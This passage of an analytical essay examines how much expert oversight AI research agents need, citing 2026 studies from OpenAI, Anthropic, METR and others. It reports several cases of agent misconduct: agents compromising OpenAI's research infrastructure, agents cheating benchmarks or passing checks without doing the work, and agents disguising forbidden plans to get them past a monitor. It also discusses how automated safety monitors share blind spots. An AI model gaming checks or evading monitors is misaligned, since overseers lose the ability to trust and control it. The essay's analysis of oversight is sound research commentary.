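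Open-source projects, whose code and review history are public, show a similar shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects, though a maintainer may read a change without leaving a record. Agents wrote 72 per cent of the review comments that did appear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI research software from 224 organisations and found that humans reviewed AI-written changes less often than others, by a median of about 8 percentage points. Among what the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably developers who run many agents at once, the share of changes with a human review fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to under 30 per cent. Some of that fall came from a change in which projects were active, since the rate in a fixed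 set of projects was 40 per cent.

AI reviewers do not seem to have removed the burden of review. In a survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used AI to understand pull requests or to guide their review, and 89 per cent checked whether the AI's comments were valid, which also takes time. The survey found no evidence that AI review solves the problem of too many pull requests, but it could not establish cause, because developers with the most to review may also be the ones who turn to AI.

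### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced that by its own measurements it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Someone has to define those tasks, and OpenAI's researchers still set the priorities, choose which results to pursue and decide whether to scale a system up. Very little of what the agents write is high-level planning.

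OpenAI also found that, over the previous six months, its researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. It adds that more complex tasks need more steering.

This is the nearest thing to a published measure of supervision in a working AI laboratory, but it counts interventions without timing them. An intervention might be a ten-second approval or an afternoon of debugging. In an eight-hour day, a researcher could deal with 48 tasks at ten minutes each, or four at two hours each.

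The figure probably also overstates the agents' performance. It covers only the tasks that succeeded, and failed ones may well have taken more of someone's time. An AI classifier sorted the tasks and left out those with uncertain outcomes. An outcome is certain when a test passes or a program runs. The omitted tasks are more likely to be ones where an expert would have had to think about whether the result meant anything.

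Across its research organisation, which includes managers and people who build infrastructure, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this comes to about 25 hours of agent time per person per day, or roughly one agent running around the clock. The New York project had 37.5 human computers per planner. Use at OpenAI varied widely. The median researcher used a little over $600 worth of agents a day at list prices, while anyone in the top tenth used more than $7,000. The heaviest users may be better at directing agents, doing work that is easier to check, or just running more expensive jobs. The spending figures are not enough to separate these explanations.

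Agents have also taken some work off the experts. Several teams held office hours to help researchers with experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. People who maintain the research systems can now spend that time improving them.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks, which is close to the premise. But this is a forecast, and the same document names computing power as another limit. Security also delayed some of the research in the summer of 2026. After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. Having more agents or more people with good research ideas would not have helped then.

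### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two questions that no test suite could settle. Each was the main question of a paper that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answer. Kirgis and colleagues asked an agent to write its own paper on each question. The original authors, who had spent months on the question, then graded the result.

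One question was about the personas language models adopt and how far anyone can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is receiving data unlike what it was built for. The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and time on specialised processors.

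The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired their own computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset the papers. Humans stepped in three times: to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, to extend the deadline by 24 hours, and to ask for a more readable draft. The authors gave the first paper a 2 and the second a 1 on the conference's scale of 1 to 6, and both scores are clear rejections.

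The agents' first ideas were good, and the authors thought them similar to their own early approaches. The problems began when the agents had to test their ideas. The agent working on personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, based on small experiments, though it had more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of this kind could work. One of its reviewers, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap".

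Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance. The AI reviews identified many of the faults that the human experts later found, such as hand-picked examples. But they listed the serious faults among many minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The reviews still needed an expert to interpret them, as did a jump in the New York office's differences. The AI reviewers may also just have been harsh. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

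Expert judgement is a much less reliable check than a test suite. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Reviewers disagree even when they do not know who wrote a paper. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which two NeurIPS committees assessed the same submissions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. Another reviewer would probably have agreed with scores as low as 1 and 2, but a research group that relied on experts to sort hundreds of better papers would often get different answers from different people.

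Two papers are a very small sample. The team reran the second question with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The team had not tested stronger models that already existed, and plans to try some of them. Several of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and they acknowledge that this could have affected the design.

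Still, of the four cases, this one best supports the premise. Routine work was almost free and the budget had room for plenty more, but more would not have helped because judgement was missing. The study faced the same limit. Each review took days and needed an expert on the question, which Kirgis and colleagues say is why they could study only two papers.

The experiment cannot show how much expert judgement the agents needed, because its design forbade the authors to give any advice. A single remark on the second day, such as "your dataset is too small to rule that out", might have rescued one of the papers. Or the agents might have needed advice every few hours, and then the authors would have saved little time by delegating.

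### Expert time per agent hour

None of the four cases includes all the figures needed to use the model of the New York office to calculate how many agents one expert can keep busy.

| Case | Planning time | Checking time | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner | About 3 hours on the guide; the reading and the trial are extra, hours not given | Most of 11 days, hours not given | Existing test suite |
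| He and colleagues | Not measured | Waiting time measured, reviewers' working hours not | Human and AI review |
| OpenAI | Not measured | Interventions counted but not timed | Varied; the intervention figure covers only tasks with a known outcome |
| Kirgis and colleagues | Not given | Days for each review, hours not given | The original authors' verdict |

The expert time available can at least be calculated for two of the cases. With 64 agents running, Sumner had at most 56 seconds for each hour that an agent worked, and none while he slept. OpenAI's researchers had about 19 minutes on average, though most of them had other things to do in that time. The New York planners had 96 seconds for each hour that one of their workers spent computing.

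Sumner ran 64 agents by dividing the work among four copies of the code, with 16 agents on each. This was workable because he had the test suite and the old program, so 64 should not be taken as the number of agents that one engineer can safely supervise in general. If he had set the agents to work on open research questions, he would have had many papers to read, each taking several days.

The amount of work done in an hour of agent time also varies. The agents on Bun together wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, and a later model may do more in an hour or need less correcting. Hours of expert time per accepted result would be a more useful measure if it included time spent on failures and later repairs. Kirgis and colleagues could collect it fairly easily in their next round. The reviewers would only have to record their hours, and some of the agents could get an hour of an author's advice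 at the start.

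## What changes when the supervised workers can plan and check

The comparison with the New York office is weakened by the fact that an AI research agent can often write its own plans. Claude wrote up the translation guide for Bun, for example, and copies of Claude reviewed the code. In the New York office, hardly any of the human computers could have written a worksheet, so every plan had to come from the dozen people who could. Blanch could not have solved a shortage of planners by hiring another fifty relief workers, but a research group might solve one by starting another fifty agents.

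This objection seems right about planning, at least for some kinds of research. It is much weaker on checking.

### How much of the work Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its own AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research group that listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated from 0 to 5 how far current systems automate each.

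At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, though somebody still has to decide what to put in the prompt. At level 5, it would find the problem, work out a solution, test it and deploy it with nobody involved. Anthropic put none of its work at level 5 and more than 90 per cent at level 3 or above. At least 64 per cent was at level 3, still under close human direction.

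Anthropic used its own models to rate itself from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work and says that the industry has no standard method. The 26 per cent could be too high if the models overrate their own work. It is harder to explain the whole rise since February that way, unless this bias grew much larger in six months.

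About 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If that number holds day and night, they work about 5 million hours a week. At the invented small commission's checking rate of 72 seconds of expert time per agent hour, they would need about 2,500 full-time experts. At six minutes per agent hour, they would need 12,600.

The reports on Anthropic's figures don't give the hours its staff spend checking, but humans evidently review very little of what the monitoring systems process. One automated monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out. In August it blocked at least 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Another reads the transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. These systems look for dangerous behaviour, not weak research,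 so the researchers presumably read their own agents' results as well.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI models, has since studied the company from the inside. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that humans remain in control and that most of the speed-up comes from using AI as a research assistant, though it saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. In informal polls and interviews, staff with access to the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

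These two numbers could be consistent if half of the work behind a new model went 12 times as fast and the other half no faster, since the whole would then go about 1.85 times as fast. But the slow half need not be expert judgement, because experiments and training runs take time too. People may also simply overrate how much a tool helps them.

METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. This counts against any claim that a lack of expert time will soon halt the company. It doesn't show what sets the pace, since a bottleneck can slow an organisation for years without stopping it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June that human code review had become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group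 says* also notes that METR's estimate of the speed-up concerns how well the models do "well specified tasks". Such tasks tend to be the easiest to check.

### Agents that chose their own methods

The best evidence that agents can plan comes from a study with a very good mechanical check. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to train ten bad habits out of small language models: agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, complying with a disguised harmful request, obeying instructions hidden in data, seeking power, being deceptive, making unsupported claims, showing social bias, leaking private information, exploiting a flawed measure of success, and hiding uncertainty. Kirchner works at Anthropic and Chen was in its fellowship programme.

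For each failure, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 first surveyed the literature. Five of them then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any result, and submitted its code to a monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results on a forum and a leaderboard, then tried again.

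The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves on each benchmark:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score)/(1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.7 has closed a quarter of the gap to 1.0. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the shares from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the appropriate root. Shares of 0.9, 0.3 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.4 but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving on one benchmark if it made no progress on another. A method got no credit if it made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

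For a human baseline, 28 researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison. The researchers had one attempt and could not test or revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also exaggerates how good the winner is. A fairer comparison would have let the researchers see a score and try again, as they would in practice.

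Model use cost about $4 an hour for each agent, so five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960, not counting the processors they trained on. At the researchers' rate of $150 an hour, one idea that took eight hours cost $1,200.

Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from the humans' ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two sets did about equally well. In New York, choosing the method was skilled work that very few people could do, but in these runs a human's choice of direction made no measurable difference.

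But all the agents had read the same survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by humans. When they worked on the habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of their methods built on an approach from a 2023 paper. The Project similarly started from Wolfram's logarithms. The people running the study had also done a lot of planning of another kind by choosing the failures, validating the benchmarks, writing the rules and keeping the hidden test out of the agents' reach. Chen and colleagues propose this division of labour, in which humans choose or build the benchmarks and later refine the promising methods.

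The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues ran on the same model but had no such score to aim for, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers.

### If planning cost nothing

In the model of the New York office, planning and checking time together limit how many workers one planner can keep busy. The table shows how many agents one expert could keep busy on the small commission, which has 1,000 hours of routine work, as planning takes less time.

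| Checking time for each agent hour | 100 hours of planning | 10 hours of planning | No planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (72 seconds) | 8.3 | 33 | 50 |
| 0.1 (6 minutes) | 5 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 (30 minutes) | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2 |

When checking takes 72 seconds per agent hour, eliminating planning time raises the limit sixfold, from 8.3 to 50. Someone who believes that agents will soon plan for themselves could reasonably expect large gains on this kind of work. With six minutes of checking, the limit cannot exceed 10 however little time planning takes, and nearly all of the gain comes from the first 90 hours saved. When an expert has to spend half an hour checking each agent hour, planning time hardly affects the limit.

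Faster agents would not raise output either, for the same reason that desk calculators would soon have left the New York planners short of time. If each agent did three times as much in an hour, the limit would fall from 50 agents to about 17, and those 17 would produce no more than the 50 did.

So the objection holds only if agents can also take over most of the checking. Suppose AI reviewers could settle nine results out of ten and pass only the tenth to an expert. A checking time of 0.1 would fall to 0.01, and one expert could direct 100 agents instead of 10. Whether that is safe depends on how reliably the AI reviewers judge the nine results the expert never sees.

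### Reviewers with the same blind spots

An AI reviewer's objection is often easy to check. If the objection is that a line of code will crash, somebody can run the line. Its approval is harder to rely on, because the reviewer may have missed a fault for the same reason the author made it. That happened with Blanch's human computers, and two copies of one language model have far more in common than two relief workers had.

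Different models also share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two related models from Meta did so 97 per cent of the time. A model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, did so more than 99 per cent of the time. Not every pair was this close, but more accurate models tended to share more of their errors, so better reviewers may also be less independent.

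Taking a majority vote among models does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but only an expert in Colombian law could have told which model to believe each time.

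These are exam questions, and reviewing a long piece of research for faults is a different task. There are many more ways to be wrong about an experiment than about a multiple-choice question, so two reviewers' errors might overlap less. Telling reviewers to assume the work is faulty may also help, as it seems to have done at Bun.

A reviewer who reads another system's conclusion may be worse off than one who starts from scratch. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a model given answers by an outside system adopts a wrong answer more readily when it resembles the mistakes the model would have made itself. A source whose errors resemble the reviewer's can therefore do much more damage than another source with the same error rate.

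Suppose one AI reviewer misses 10 per cent of serious faults. If a second reviewer with unrelated weaknesses also misses 10 per cent of those, 1 per cent get through. If the second reviewer instead misses 80 per cent of them because it shares the first one's weaknesses, 8 per cent get through. An expert who treated the two approvals as independent would then underestimate the risk eightfold.

Agents can also satisfy a check without doing the task, as some did at Bun. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In the study by Chen and colleagues, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and some had disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. No cheating attempt became a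 reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and confirmed the cases, so the 2.4 per cent leaves out any cheating that the model failed to recognise.

### When every number is right

The differencing test worked because the entries of a table constrain one another. Research results rarely do so as tightly. An experiment can run without errors, produce the same numbers every time, and still measure the wrong thing.

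Agents have become good at testing whether a paper's numbers are reproducible. In CORE-Bench, a benchmark described in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to rerun everything. The success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024, and fifteen months later models had nearly solved the benchmark. This spares reviewers a tedious job. But a successful rerun shows only that the results follow from the code and data, much as the differencing test showed only that the entries were consistent.

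The New York planners had a formula that showed whether the spacing of the arc tan table was too wide, which they could not have learned by checking its entries. There is no comparable formula for telling whether an experiment on a small model is evidence about a large one, or whether the experiment's question was worth asking.

Bowkis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that this could defeat automated research on AI safety even if the agents are honest and capable. They claim that such research includes important tasks with no clear standard of success. Humans judge these tasks unreliably, so agents' work on them will contain systematic errors that neither the humans nor other agents notice. The results then look convincing, and people come to trust a system that is not safe. This is worse than an obvious failure because nobody knows there is anything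 left to fix.

Someone could accept this argument and still think that agents will take over much of the checking, because plenty of research consists of tasks with a clear standard. Chen and colleagues say they chose their topic partly because it has such a standard, and warn that their results may not carry over to work that is hard to supervise. The disagreement is about how much of research is hard to supervise and how much depends on that part. It could be small and still take up most of an expert's attention if one wrong judgement about what to measure can spoil a thousand correct experiments.

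### Where to spend expert hours

An organisation can respond to a shortage of expert time in several ways, and all of them use some of it.

Reusable task templates are closest to what Blanch did. One scheme for primes served 8,361 entries, and Chen and colleagues used one set of rules and monitors for ten failures. If an expert spends 300 hours on a template for 30 similar commissions, that is 10 hours each, which puts the work in the middle column of the table above. With 72 seconds of checking the gain is fourfold, but with six minutes it is less than double. Templates also need upkeep. Chen and colleagues point out that someone has to curate the benchmarks again for each new model, because the old tasks are too easy for more capable models. A mistake in a template also spreads to every job that uses it, so its author should probably spend some of those 300 hours having another expert look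 for flaws.

Independent checks can reduce checking time, so they are more useful than templates on most jobs. If a check takes 200 expert hours to build and cuts checking from six minutes per agent hour to 72 seconds, it saves 0.08 hours per agent hour. After 2,500 agent hours, which 64 agents would work in less than two days, it has saved as much time as it took to build. Real independence is hard to get. A model from another company may not be independent enough, because unrelated models often share errors. A hidden test, a different method or fresh data is more likely to be independent, as Thompson's logarithms were for the Project.

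For questions with no such test, a person has to do the independent check, which is slow. METR's work at Anthropic drew on about 11 weeks of access to internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also judged that the public version of the report understated the acceleration of AI R&D. A reviewer who shared Anthropic's assumptions might never have raised these disagreements. Other experts cannot easily check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

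Sampling by risk takes the least human time. If each of the 50 transcripts that reach a human at Anthropic every week takes an hour to read, the job needs little more than one full-time person. The workload need not grow when the number of agents doubles, because the company can move the cut-off for human review. But experts see only the transcripts that the automated system flags as suspicious, and a shared blind spot would keep the worst cases from reaching them.

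Also checking a random sample would partly fix this. If experts examine 300 results chosen at random and find no serious fault, they can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all the results have one. At two hours each, that takes 600 hours. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 results and 6,000 hours. Sampling still only catches faults that an expert would recognise, so it does not answer Bowkis and colleagues.

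Training more expert overseers is the only response that adds judgement instead of rationing it, but also the only one that takes up expert time long before giving any back. Suppose an experienced researcher teaches a newcomer for five hours a week for a year, or about 250 hours. If each hour of an agent's work needs six minutes of checking, the researcher could have checked 2,500 hours of agents' work in that time. Once fully trained, the newcomer can make up the 250 hours in just over six weeks. On these numbers training is well worth the time, but AI use can change a lot in a year. The share of work that Claude leads at Anthropic went from almost nothing to a quarter in six months. By the time the newcomer is ready, the group may be running several times as many agents.

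The training new overseers need has probably changed as well. If the result on human-guided directions holds up, they need less practice in picking methods and more in building tests and noticing when a good score is meaningless. People usually learn these skills by running experiments and getting them wrong. Agents now run many of those experiments, so a research group may have to reserve some for its trainees and accept that those experiments will take longer.
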